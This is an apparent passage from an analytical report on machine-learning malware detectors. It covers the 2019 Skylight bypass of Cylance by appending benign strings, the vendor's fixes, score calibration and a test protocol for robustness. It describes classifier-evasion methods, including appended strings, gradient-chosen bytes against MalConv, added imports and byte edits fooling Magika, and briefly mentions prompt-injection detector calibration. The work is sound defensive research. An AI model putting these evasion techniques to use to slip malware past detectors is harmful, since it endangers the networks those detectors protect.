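Skylight next tried the method on ten malicious programs from the Center for Internet Security's list of the most common malware of May 2019, and reported success with all ten. It joked that nearly all of them had gone from "the most evil file on the planet" to a friendly neighbour, which suggests that most started close to -1. A method that worked on only 74% of such files would still succeed on all ten in a random sample about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the method works on nearly all of them.

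The larger test used 384 malicious files from online collections. According to Vice, about 84% of them (roughly 323) passed after Skylight added the text once. When Skylight added the same text several times, 88.54% (340) passed, about 17 more than before, and 44 still did not. The scores of the files that stayed on the malicious side after one addition had also moved, some of them a long way.

The average score rose from -0.92 to +0.63 with one addition and to +0.75 with several. These averages shouldn't be converted to log-odds. An average of +0.63 could mean that every file scored about +0.63, or that 84% scored +0.94 and 16% stayed at -1. The starting average of -0.92 likewise doesn't show how many files were close to the limit. Estimating the effect on saturated files would require each file's score before and after, with enough digits to convert both to log-odds.

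Skylight also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and the product did not stop it even after it started behaving maliciously. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the machine-learning verdict took precedence. This would explain how changing the model's score could be enough to get a file past the whole product. In *When machine learning is hacked*, Mello quotes the industry analyst Fernando Montenegro, who warned against relying on a single model for an answer.

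Skylight tested no other vendor's product. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that whether this approach would work elsewhere depended on how much weight a product gives to its model. He suspected that a few other products were vulnerable to the same research process, though probably not to the same text.

### Cylance's reply and its three fixes

Three days after Skylight published its findings, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal. The company said the technique could get past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and pointed out that the product had other defences, such as memory protection and script control. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a security note from CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the company's own testing found a success rate of 50%.

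The company was right that the method did not work on every file, since 44 files were still detected after repeated additions. Skylight's description was fair if "universal" means that one unchanged addition works on many different files. The gap between 50% and 84% could come from differences in the malware collections, product versions or definitions of success. It matters less than it seems to, because even at 50%, an attacker with two malicious programs would have a 75% chance of getting at least one through, if the outcomes were independent. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort with either figure.

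BlackBerry Cylance described three fixes:

1. It added checks to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
2. It changed the model to detect when certain features had a disproportionate weight.
3. It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The first fix deals with added text before the model scores the file. The second addresses how many small pieces of benign evidence can outweigh everything else. The third makes some of the text useless to an attacker, but it could bring back false alarms if the features involved had helped the model recognise legitimate games. The company gave no false positive rate for the repaired model when it announced the fixes.

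The company had already updated its cloud scoring by then and promised new software for customers' computers within days, which was faster than Ashkenazy had expected. He told SearchSecurity that a blocklist-style patch would be quick to make and easy to defeat, and that a proper repair would require new feature selection, much less dependence on strings, retraining and careful validation. The third fix meets part of that description. Three days seems short for the rest, although the company may have continued the work afterwards.

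In September, BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported the results of an outside test. The testing company SE Labs modified several types of widespread malware with Skylight's technique and some additional ones, and the updated product detected every variation. This is good evidence that the fixes stopped the published method, but weaker evidence about new methods, because BlackBerry Cylance commissioned the test and its announcement gave neither the number of files nor details of the additional techniques.

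By the end of July, BlackBerry Cylance had told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the flaw and sent the patch to customers automatically. But on 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus, and that it had been unable to check the business edition. Both accounts can be true only if the company's statement did not cover the home edition.

### CERT/CC's doubts about the repair

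CERT/CC published its note on 1 August. It expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used from working and to make similar methods harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised customers to install the patch and keep additional layers of protection.

CERT/CC had not tested the patched model. It based its judgement on other neural networks, such as those for face recognition and self-driving cars, which researchers had repeatedly fooled. Images are easier to alter than programs, since a picture stays valid after a change to almost any pixel. CERT/CC acknowledged this difference and wrote that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limits attackers.

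*Adversarial Malware Binaries* had already described an attack on MalConv, the raw-byte network, in 2018. Skylight's result also shows that a file's structure doesn't protect a detector if the file can carry extra content that its program ignores. CERT/CC's conclusion therefore seems reasonable, but an analogy with images doesn't justify "almost certainly". How much freedom the remaining features leave has to be measured, and SE Labs measured it only for the variations it tried.

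### The dispute over disclosure

Security researchers usually tell a vendor about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a fix. Ashkenazy and Zini went to Vice before they contacted Cylance. They told SearchSecurity that they considered their finding a "passive bypass", not a software vulnerability. The distinction has some basis, because the model was calculating its scores as designed, with no programming error to correct. But customers faced the same risk either way. BlackBerry Cylance called it a vulnerability, and CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, although the note listed no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw.

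Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called Skylight "completely irresponsible", while granting that it had found a real problem. In Skylight's defence, it did not name the game in July, which made it harder for attackers to copy the method at once, and after publication it gave Cylance the technical details needed for a fix. Its decision to release the text itself in September is harder to defend, because the same update reported that the home edition was still vulnerable.

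### The product after 2019

The case became a standard example of an attack on a machine-learning system. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model give the wrong answer.

BlackBerry kept the product for another five years. The engine still used centroids in 2024, although Ashkenazy had recommended removing such lists or reducing their influence. In December 2024, BlackBerry agreed to sell the Cylance endpoint security business for $160 million in cash, before adjustments, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Arctic Wolf to acquire Cylance*. BlackBerry had paid $1.4 billion for the whole company, but the two deals covered different assets, and there is no evidence in the record that the bypass lowered the price.

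Security MEA's *Arctic Wolf Completes Acquisition of Cylance Assets* (Arctic Wolf, 2025) reported that Arctic Wolf completed the purchase on 3 February 2025 and launched Aurora Endpoint Security the same day. The product was still on sale in August 2026, when Arctic Wolf (2026) announced that it had won an industry award. The announcement doesn't mention Cylance's engine, so it leaves open how much of the old technology is still in use and whether other developers can still license the engine separately.

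The 2019 model was probably replaced long ago, even if some of the engine remains. Permeh told Vice that Cylance retrained its models about every six months. At that rate, there would have been about 14 new versions by late 2026, and the score shift that Skylight measured on the old model can't be assumed to apply to any of them.

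## How to check whether near-certainty is justified

A score of -0.999999 implies that only one in two million files with that score is benign, but nothing in training tests that figure. Training produces extreme scores because they reduce a penalty on files whose labels are already known. The error rate on new files can be thousands of times higher than the score implies.

### Why training pushes scores to the limit

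Neural networks and boosted trees usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that depends on the log-odds $L$ a model gives to each training file. For a malicious file, the loss is

$$\ell = \ln(1+e^{-L})$$

and for a benign file the sign of $L$ is reversed. A malicious file costs 0.69 at log-odds of 0, 0.018 at 4, and 0.00005 at 10. The loss never reaches zero, so once the model has every training file on the correct side, larger log-odds still reduce it. Doubling all the weights in the toy classifier, for example, would double the sample file's log-odds, although the evidence about the file would be the same as before.

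Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if a model classifies every file in a set correctly, multiplying all its log-odds by a larger number always lowers the loss on that set. In practice, the loss falls by less and less as the log-odds grow, and developers eventually stop training. Many also use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues drew attention to overconfidence in image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). In one 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Larger networks and those with less weight decay tended to be worse calibrated, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause. Late in training, the network's probabilities on test images became less accurate while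 its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A vendor that stopped training early to get better probabilities might therefore lose some detections.

Malware collections make extreme scores especially easy to reach. Saxe and Berlin point out that most malicious files with different hashes are automatically generated copies of the same programs, altered to get past signatures. A family with 10,000 copies counts 10,000 times in the loss, so putting large weights on whatever the copies share reduces the loss a lot. In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, Harang and Ducau (2018) of the security company Sophos describe a model whose training month included 1,365 WannaCry files, or 6.7% of the WannaCry files they had collected. The model gave high confidence to 97.65% of all the WannaCry files in the collection. That confidence may be justified for further copies of WannaCry, but it doesn't show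 how often the model is wrong about an unfamiliar program that shares some features with WannaCry.

### High confidence far from the training data

A model can also be nearly certain about files unlike any it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Between layers, these networks keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features.

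If someone multiplies all of a file's features by a steadily growing factor, the input eventually enters and stays in a region where the log-odds change linearly with that factor. Under a mild condition on the weights, the log-odds then rise or fall without limit from almost any starting point, so the confidence approaches 100% even though no training data is nearby.

The theorem requires features that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Some malware features, such as file sizes and counts, have no natural maximum, but yes/no features do. Saxe and Berlin take the logarithm of each feature, which slows the growth. The design of the network matters too. According to Skylight, the 2019 Cylance model applied tanh or a sigmoid after each multiplication, which would limit its log-odds. A set of decision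 trees also has limited log-odds, but in both cases the limit may be far higher than the data can justify.

Hein and colleagues proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising high confidence on them. Harang and Ducau instead designed a network with several competing outputs for each class, which agree only near the training data. Their confidence measure therefore falls for unfamiliar files, while an ordinary malware score may not.

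In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the newest designs were both highly accurate and well calibrated. This was evidence against the earlier view that accurate modern networks are bound to be overconfident. Using 300 times as many images in the first stage of training had no consistent effect on calibration. Within most model families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on altered ones. Calibration still generally worsened as the images became more distorted. These results suggest that the choice of network design is important, but they don't show how any particular vendor's malware detector behaves.

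### Comparing implied and observed errors

The basic check is to count how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence:

1. Train the model on files first seen before a certain date and test it on later ones. A random split would put copies of the same program in both groups.
2. Keep only the scores that the model itself calculated, and record the log-odds before any rounding.
3. Group the files by log-odds, with separate groups for malicious and benign verdicts.
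4. Add up the implied error probabilities in each group to get the expected number of errors. For one file, this probability is $1/(1+e^{|L|})$.
5. Count the actual errors and compare the two totals.

Grouping by log-odds separates extreme scores from one another. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width probability bins, and the top one covers every probability above 93.3%. A file with log-odds of 2.7 would share that bin with one at 19.1. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that most predictions from a well-trained network should fall in the highest bins, and uses bins with equal numbers of samples instead. This divides the high probabilities more finely, but each bin can still cover a wide range of log-odds.

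The invented results below are for 100,000 later files, about half of them malicious. For simplicity, every file in a group has the same implied error rate.

| Log-odds | Files | Implied error rate | Expected errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 or more | 40,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.02 | 40 |
| 5.3 to 14.5 | 8,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 20 |
| 0 to 5.3 | 2,000 | 1 in 10 | 200 | 220 |
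| Below 0 (benign verdict) | 50,000 | 1 in 100 | 500 | 500 |

The top group has 2,000 times as many errors as its scores imply, yet the usual measures of calibration hardly register the problem. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of files in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

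Here $n_b$ is the number of files in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The result for the table is 0.0007, or 0.07%. Guo and colleagues typically found 4% to 10% in uncorrected networks, so this detector looks excellent. The top group contributes little because error rates of 0.0000005 and 0.001 differ by only about 0.001. Maximum calibration error doesn't help either, because it reports only the worst bin, which is the group from 0 to 5.3, where the error rate is 11% instead of 10%.

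The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a file is malicious and the outcome, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Lower is better, and this detector gets 0.0075. Correcting the top group's scores to match its error rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower the Brier score by only 0.0000004. A single file can add at most 1 to the sum before averaging.

Cross-entropy on the test files responds more strongly, because a wrong verdict at log-odds of 14.5 adds 14.5 to the total loss. The same correction would reduce average cross-entropy by about 6%. A tester who wants to know about the extreme scores should still directly report the expected and actual errors for files with those scores.

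The labels also need checking. Saxe and Berlin labelled a file malicious if at least 30% of about 55 antivirus engines flagged it and benign if none did, and they discarded the files in between. This gives cleaner labels, but it probably removes many of the hardest cases and makes the measured error rate too low. The measured rate could also be too high, because some of the 40 apparent errors in the table might be new malware that no engine recognised yet. An analyst would have to examine them, since a few wrong labels can change the result when the error rate is this small.

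### How many files a near-certain score needs

Even perfect labels leave the problem of sample size. If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent files is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To support an error rate of $\varepsilon$ or lower with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

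A score of -0.999999 implies an error rate of 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million. To support that rate, a tester would need about 6 million files in that score group with no errors.

| Score | Implied error rate | Error-free files needed |
|---|---|---|
| -0.99 | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| -0.9999 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| -0.999999 | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |
| -0.99999999 | 1 in 200 million | 600 million |

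A single error raises the number of files needed to justify a score of -0.999999 to about 9.5 million. Harang and Ducau collected 3 million Windows files a month from a service that gathers threat data. Two months of those files would be enough only if they all scored near -0.999999 and the model classified every one correctly.

The files would also have to be independent, and copies of the same malware are not. If a model classifies one WannaCry file correctly, it will probably get the next thousand right too, so those thousand add much less evidence than a thousand unrelated programs. Benign files have the same problem when many are versions of one application. A tester can reduce the problem by counting each family or product once, but then 6 million independent cases are even harder to find.

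The calculation also works in reverse. If the model makes no errors on 40,000 independent files, the test supports an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, or log-odds of 9.5. The model may be right to give some of those files log-odds of 19, but the test can't confirm it.

### Why the share of malware matters

A test result also depends on how many of the files are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and flags 0.1% of benign files, and one file in 10,000 on a network is malicious. Out of 10 million files, 1,000 are malicious, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 benign files, so only about 9% of the flagged files are malicious.

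At this share of malware, the company with 1,000 computers in the first section would get one malicious file every two days and about five false alarms a day. Saxe and Berlin found that their top false alarms included antivirus installers and some "dubious tools" used by their own developers.

Extreme scores have the same problem. In the invented test, 99.9% of the files in the top group were malicious. That group contained about 80% of all the malware and 0.08% of the benign files. If those rates stayed the same on the network above, only about 9% of the files scoring -0.999999 or beyond would be malicious. The detector would separate the two types of file just as well, but there would be far more benign files for each malicious one.

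Saxe and Berlin correct for this with a "threat score", the probability that a file is malicious given both its original score $s$ and the share of malware on the customer's network. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(m\mid s)=\frac{p(s\mid m)\,P(m)}{p(s\mid m)\,P(m)+p(s\mid b)\,(1-P(m))}$$

Here $P(m)$ is the assumed share of malware. The terms $p(s\mid m)$ and $p(s\mid b)$ measure how common the score is among malicious and benign test files. Saxe and Berlin estimated both by smoothing the test scores, so the correction uses the detector's observed errors rather than its stated confidence.

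If a score is already well calibrated on a test set, the correction for a different share of malware is simply an addition to the log-odds:

$$L_{\text{network}} = L_{\text{test}} + \ln\frac{P_{\text{network}}}{1-P_{\text{network}}} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}}{1-P_{\text{test}}}$$

Saxe and Berlin's dataset had 350,016 malicious files and 81,910 benign ones, about 4.3 to 1. If instead only one file in 10,000 is malicious, every file's log-odds of being malicious fall by 10.7. For a file scored -0.99999999, the odds drop from 200 million to 1 to about 4,700 to 1. A file scored -0.99995 is then about as likely to be benign as malicious.

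The share of malware on a network is usually a guess, and a guess that is ten times too high adds 2.3 to every file's log-odds. Saxe and Berlin's smoothing is also a problem for saturated scores. They used a window of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their estimates near the malicious end blend scores whose log-odds range from about 4.6 upwards. Smoothing the log-odds instead would keep those scores apart, but a tester would still need enough benign files with extreme scores to estimate how common such files are.

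### Whether confidence still ranks errors as malware changes

A detector with badly calibrated probabilities can still be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. That would be enough to decide which verdicts an analyst should check first. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 90%, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors.

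In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested this ranking over time with a framework called AURORA. Their main dataset had 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of them malicious. They trained the detectors on the 67,953 apps from 2021. Each month after that, the detectors classified the new apps and then received correct labels for 400 of them, mainly ones they were uncertain about. The main comparison covered 16 combinations of a detector and a confidence measure, each run five times over the 30 months. Where possible, the researchers calculated confidence from the model's raw outputs so that rounding would not create ties.

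The 400 least confident verdicts each month contained 17% to 31% of that month's errors, depending on the method. A random selection would have contained about 12%. Confidence therefore helped find errors, but even the best method left more than two-thirds of them among the more confident verdicts.

The most confident verdicts were sometimes the least accurate. DRMD, the detector with the highest F1 score, was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of verdicts, which was higher than its overall error rate. CADE, which measures how far an app is from the centre of each known class, was wrong on 16.8% of its most confident 1%. These methods would fail the check in the invented table badly, because the most confident group would have more errors than the groups below it.

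The ranking of verdicts by confidence also tended to get worse over time. Herzog and colleagues measured how often a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Between the first and last six months, this rate fell from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin, a neural network, and from 0.62 to 0.48 for one version of another detector, HCC. The rate trended downward in 13 of the 16 combinations. The ranking can get worse even when detection improves. On another dataset, DeepDrebin's F1 score rose while its ranking measure fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

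This was a hard test, and the best average F1 was only 43.5%. On two older datasets, detection stayed roughly level or improved, and the errors were fewer and easier to rank. All the data came from Android apps with the same general type of features, so the exact figures can't be applied to Windows detectors.

Harang and Ducau's Windows results are more encouraging because confidence fell, as it should, when files became less like the training data. They trained a separate model on each month of files from January 2017 to April 2018 and used each model to score files from later months. The share of files scored with high confidence fell by about four percentage points a quarter, and the share scored with low confidence rose by about one.

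The model from January 2017 had never seen WannaCry, but it gave high confidence to 55.9% of the later WannaCry files and detected more than 99.9% of those high-confidence files. HWorld was also missing from the model's training month. The model gave high confidence to only 2.75% of HWorld files and detected 94.3% of those high-confidence files. High confidence was therefore much more reliable for WannaCry than for HWorld. Both detection rates cover only malicious files, so they don't measure how often the model was confidently wrong about benign ones.

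### Conformal credibility

Conformal methods compare a new file with known files from each class. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, a short University of Toronto study by Yang, Lie and Papernot, explains the version in Transcendent, a tool that looks for files unlike the training data. For each class, Transcendent calculates a p-value, the share of known files in the class that are at least as unusual for that class as the new file. Credibility is the p-value for the class that the model predicted. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

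For example, suppose a model classifies a file as malicious. Of 1,000 known malicious files, 30 are at least as unusual for malware as this one, so its credibility is 0.03. Of 1,000 known benign files, only 5 are as unusual for benign software, so the confidence is 0.995. The file looks very different from benign software, but it doesn't look much like known malware either. A score near -1 could hide this. Transcendent can multiply the two numbers, which gives about 0.03 and marks the file as unfamiliar.

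The result depends on how the tool measures "unusual". One version uses the distance from the boundary between malicious and benign, so a strange file far out on the malicious side can seem typical of malware. Hein and colleagues described the same weakness. Yang, Lie and Papernot point out that Transcendent can accept a file for this reason when CADE, which measures distance from the centre of a class, flags it.

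The study used detectors trained on 22,306 Windows files and 45,489 Android apps and tested on files from two months after the training period, with each result averaged over 30 runs. It covered deliberate attacks on the drift detectors, so it doesn't show how well credibility works for finding ordinary errors.

Herzog and colleagues compared credibility with ordinary confidence as a way to find errors, and credibility had no clear advantage. With DeepDrebin as the underlying model, the 400 verdicts with the lowest credibility contained 25% to 27% of the month's errors, depending on the version of Transcendent. The 400 with the lowest DeepDrebin confidence contained 30%. The ranking by credibility also deteriorated faster. The comparison isn't exact, because the two approaches selected different apps for labelling and so trained on different data.

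### What temperature scaling repairs

Once a tester knows that a model is overconfident, the simplest correction is to divide all its log-odds by the same positive number, the temperature $T$:

$$L' = \frac{L}{T}, \qquad s' = -\tanh\left(\frac{L}{2T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. The developer chooses the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled files that the model did not train on. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks, reducing ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% in a 110-layer image classifier.

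Temperature scaling can't change the order of the files, because it divides all log-odds by the same positive number, $T$. Suppose $T$ is 2.5. The file at -0.99999999 goes from log-odds of 19.1 to 7.6, and its score becomes -0.999. The threshold of -0.6 goes from log-odds of 1.4 to 0.55, which makes it -0.27 on the new scale. The gap in log-odds between the file and the threshold shrinks from 17.7 to 7.1.

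Temperature scaling also shrinks the effect of each feature change. A change that removed one unit of log-odds now removes 0.4, so the file still crosses the threshold on the 18th change. The corrected score is less alarming, but an attacker needs the same changes as before. If the vendor leaves the threshold at -0.6 on the new scale, the file crosses on the 16th change because the vendor has in effect moved the threshold, which it could have done without temperature scaling.

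*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the same limit in detectors for prompt injection, which is text written to take control of a language model. Temperature scaling cut one detector's ECE from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but at a probability threshold of 0.5 the detector still flagged 38.25% of a set of difficult harmless inputs. No verdict changed because temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which can't move a score across 0.5.

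A single temperature may also fail to correct every part of the scale. In the invented test, the top group would need a temperature of at least 2.1 to match its observed error rate, while the group from 0 to 5.3 would need only about 1.05. The best single temperature could therefore leave the extreme scores overconfident, so the tester should repeat the count for each group on fresh files. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, can also correct for a different share of malware. It also keeps the scores in the same order, as long as the multiplier is positive.

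Temperature scaling can backfire when a detector is very accurate. If the detector makes no errors on the calibration files, cross-entropy keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which makes every score more extreme. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either not allowing temperatures below 1 or adding a small adjustment that keeps the temperature from approaching zero. The first option prevents the correction from making scores more extreme, but only more files can show how overconfident the scores already were.

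A temperature that suits this month's files may not suit next year's. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) warns that a model can lose its calibration when conditions change after training. In *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (2026), a malware detector's accuracy was only 57.7% after such a change, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The uncorrected model still did better than all the recalibrated versions in that comparison. Vendors therefore need to repeat the check on recent files and keep the uncorrected log-odds to compare one period with the next.

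## How to measure the effect of small feature changes

Malware authors can keep changing a file until a classifier passes it, so vendors need to know how far small changes move a score. A calibration test doesn't measure this, because a model could be right about every file it scores at -0.9999 and still pass the same files after a few additions. The changes have to move a file's log-odds past the classifier's threshold, and how many changes that takes depends partly on the type of model.

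### Additions in a linear model

In a linear model, such as the toy classifier, the effect of several changes is exactly the sum of their separate effects. If each feature $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, the total change in log-odds is

$$\Delta L = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

The toy file starts with log-odds of 4.0. Adding a valid signature lowers the log-odds by 2.0 and adding some resources lowers them by 1.5, so they end at 0.5 in either order. But each feature's effect on the score depends on the order. The signature changes the score by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.60 if it is added after the resources, because the file is then on a steeper part of the curve.

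Adding log-odds is also the correct way to combine independent evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each feature contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in malware to its frequency in benign files. For example, a text string that appears in 9% of malware and 10% of benign files contributes ln(0.9), or about -0.105. An analyst would reasonably ignore one such string, but 66 of them would cancel the +6.9 contributed by a feature that is 1,000 times as common in malware as in benign files. About 170 would eliminate the 17.7-unit margin of the file that scored -0.99999999.

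This calculation is right only if the strings are independent. Strings from one program usually appear together, so 170 of them may provide little more evidence than one. Training partly corrects for this, because a linear model can split one weight among strings that always occur together. Training can't correct for combinations that were missing from the training files, such as text from fifty unrelated programs inside one piece of malware.

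Attackers can also add evidence more freely than they can remove it, because removing malicious features may break the program, while benign ones can be added as long as the file has room. Skylight exploited this in 2019 by adding text from a game. A later section covers models that resist such additions.

### Steps in trees and slopes in networks

The output of a set of decision trees changes in steps. Suppose one tree tests whether a file has more than 50 imports. The toy file has 41, so adding nine doesn't change that tree's result, but adding ten does.

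The effect of one change can also depend on another, so feature changes in tree models need to be tested in combination. Suppose the tree's value falls from +0.4 to -0.6 only if the file has both more than 50 imports and some resources. Adding ten imports or adding resources would have no effect alone, but doing both would lower the score by one unit of log-odds.

In a neural network, the gradient gives the slope of the log-odds with respect to each feature. For small changes, it predicts the total effect approximately:

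$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i$$

The gradient's prediction gets worse as the changes get larger. In the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied, it is exact until the input enters a different region, where the network computes a different weighted sum of the features. A yes/no feature can't change by a small amount because it can only be 0 or 1. The gradient can therefore suggest which changes to try, but the tester has to score the changed file to measure their effect.

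Raw bytes are harder still, because the numerical order of byte values means little. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* therefore calculated gradients for the eight numbers that MalConv uses to represent each byte, then picked real byte values that fitted the gradient's direction. The test used 200 malicious files and a MalConv network trained on about 6,600 files. Adding up to 10,000 of these bytes to the end of each file, less than 1% of the network's input, got 60% of the files past the detector. Adding random bytes had little effect.

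The 60% could be too high or too low for other versions of MalConv. The training set was small and the network took in half as many bytes as the original, which may have made evasion easier. But the added bytes went near the end of the file, where the average gradient was much smaller than near the start, and this may have made evasion harder.

### Detection as imports accumulate

*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova et al., 2026) measured how detection falls as a file imports more functions. The dataset had 3,799 Windows programs, 678 of them malicious, with 2,713 yes/no features for imported functions. The detector combined two random forests (sets of separately trained decision trees) with two logistic regressions (linear models). It classified programs as malware or as one of five benign categories, such as office tools and multimedia software.

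The researchers added imports to the malware's feature vectors and never removed any. They compared three ways of choosing the additions. A neural network picked imports to suit each file, a simple rule picked the most common imports in the benign category that the file already most resembled, and a control picked imports at random. The table gives the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

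| Imports added | Chosen for each file | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 30 | 16% | 61% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Which imports were added mattered more than how many. Adding five imports chosen for each file lowered detection more than adding 50 random ones, so a tester who tried only random additions would have called this detector stable. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the detection rate when 20 chosen imports were added.

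These are detection rates, so they don't measure how much each import lowered the log-odds. The effects probably weren't additive, because the detector averages the probabilities from its four models instead of their log-odds. The detector also had a starting detection rate of only 87.5%, which is lower than a commercial product would need.

### Feature vectors and working files

A tester can write any numbers into a feature vector, but there may be no working file with those values. In the toy classifier, changing the signature feature from "missing" to "present" takes one edit to the vector, but signing a real file requires a certificate and would also increase the file's size. Adding an import likewise changes the import count and perhaps the entropy of a section. The vector in a feature-only test may therefore describe a file that nobody could build, or leave out side effects that would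 move the score in the other direction.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of requiring modified files to stay valid. They tested Magika, a Google model that identifies file types but doesn't detect malware itself. Gmail's malware pipeline uses Magika's output to help choose a specialised scanner, so a misidentified malicious PDF can go to a scanner for another format. The version they tested reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the start, middle and end.

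The first test ignored the rules of the file formats and changed whichever bytes had the most effect. With five changed bytes per file, Magika misidentified 90% of 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types. The second test used seven common formats and changed only bytes that could vary without breaking the file. Reaching 90% then took 13 changed bytes per file. Keeping the files valid more than doubled the number of changes needed, although the comparison isn't exact because the two tests covered different formats.

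Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed bytes doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, since a file with 1,000 changed bytes is just as dangerous as one with fewer if it still works. The number is still useful for comparing models or defences. In a demonstration with Gmail's permission, the researchers sent one altered malicious PDF to a second account they controlled, and it arrived. They also had to get past checks that didn't involve Magika. Google has since deployed a defence.

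A valid format doesn't guarantee a working program. Dautartas and colleagues distinguish files that are valid but don't run, files that run but no longer do anything malicious, and files that keep all their malicious functions. Only the last kind counts as evasion here. Nasr and colleagues checked malicious behaviour for the files in their demonstration, but not for every file format.

Dautartas and colleagues also rebuilt ten real malicious files with 50 added imports each and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. On average, 48.7 of about 71 engines flagged the originals and 22.3 flagged the changed versions. At least 12 engines still flagged each changed file. They built the files so that the original functions would keep working, but reported no test of whether the malicious behaviour survived.

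The added imports may not explain the whole drop, because rebuilding a file also changes its structure. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added a section of text and altered some metadata in 39 malicious files that Windows Defender had detected, and Defender then missed 10 of them. They attributed this to the change in structure, since Defender doesn't interpret the text. A control file, rebuilt in the same way but without the chosen imports, would have separated the effect of the imports from the effect of rebuilding.

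### A test protocol for near-certain files

The following protocol measures how much change a detector can withstand on the files it is most certain about:

1. Choose malicious files that the model scores beyond a fixed limit, such as -0.99. Use files from after the training period, limit the number from any one family, and exclude scores from lists or centroids. Fix the selection before the test begins.
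2. Decide which changes to permit and how many to allow per file. A test of additive changes should leave the program's existing content alone.
3. Work on isolated machines, with the exact model that the product uses.
4. Apply the changes one after another without undoing the earlier ones. After each change, record the log-odds before any rounding.
5. Run the original and changed files in the same isolated environment and compare their behaviour. Exclude files that no longer work and report how many there were. If the original shows no malicious behaviour there, the comparison can't confirm that the changed file works.
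6. Run two controls: random changes of the same size, and files rebuilt without the chosen changes.
7. Repeat the test with a more thorough search until the results stop getting worse for the detector.

The third step matters because results from a similar model can be too optimistic. When Nasr and colleagues designed changes on one retrained copy of Magika and tried them on another, changing ten bytes succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when they designed the changes on the target itself. An attacker with several copies did much better than 35%, so a vendor shouldn't rely on the lower figure for protection.

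Three results summarise the test. The median shift is the typical loss of log-odds after a fixed number of changes, and the worst shift is the largest loss for any file. The number of changes needed to cross the threshold shows how close each file is to evading detection. If a file has not crossed the threshold when the test reaches its limit of, say, 100 changes, the tester should record "more than 100" and keep the file in the results.

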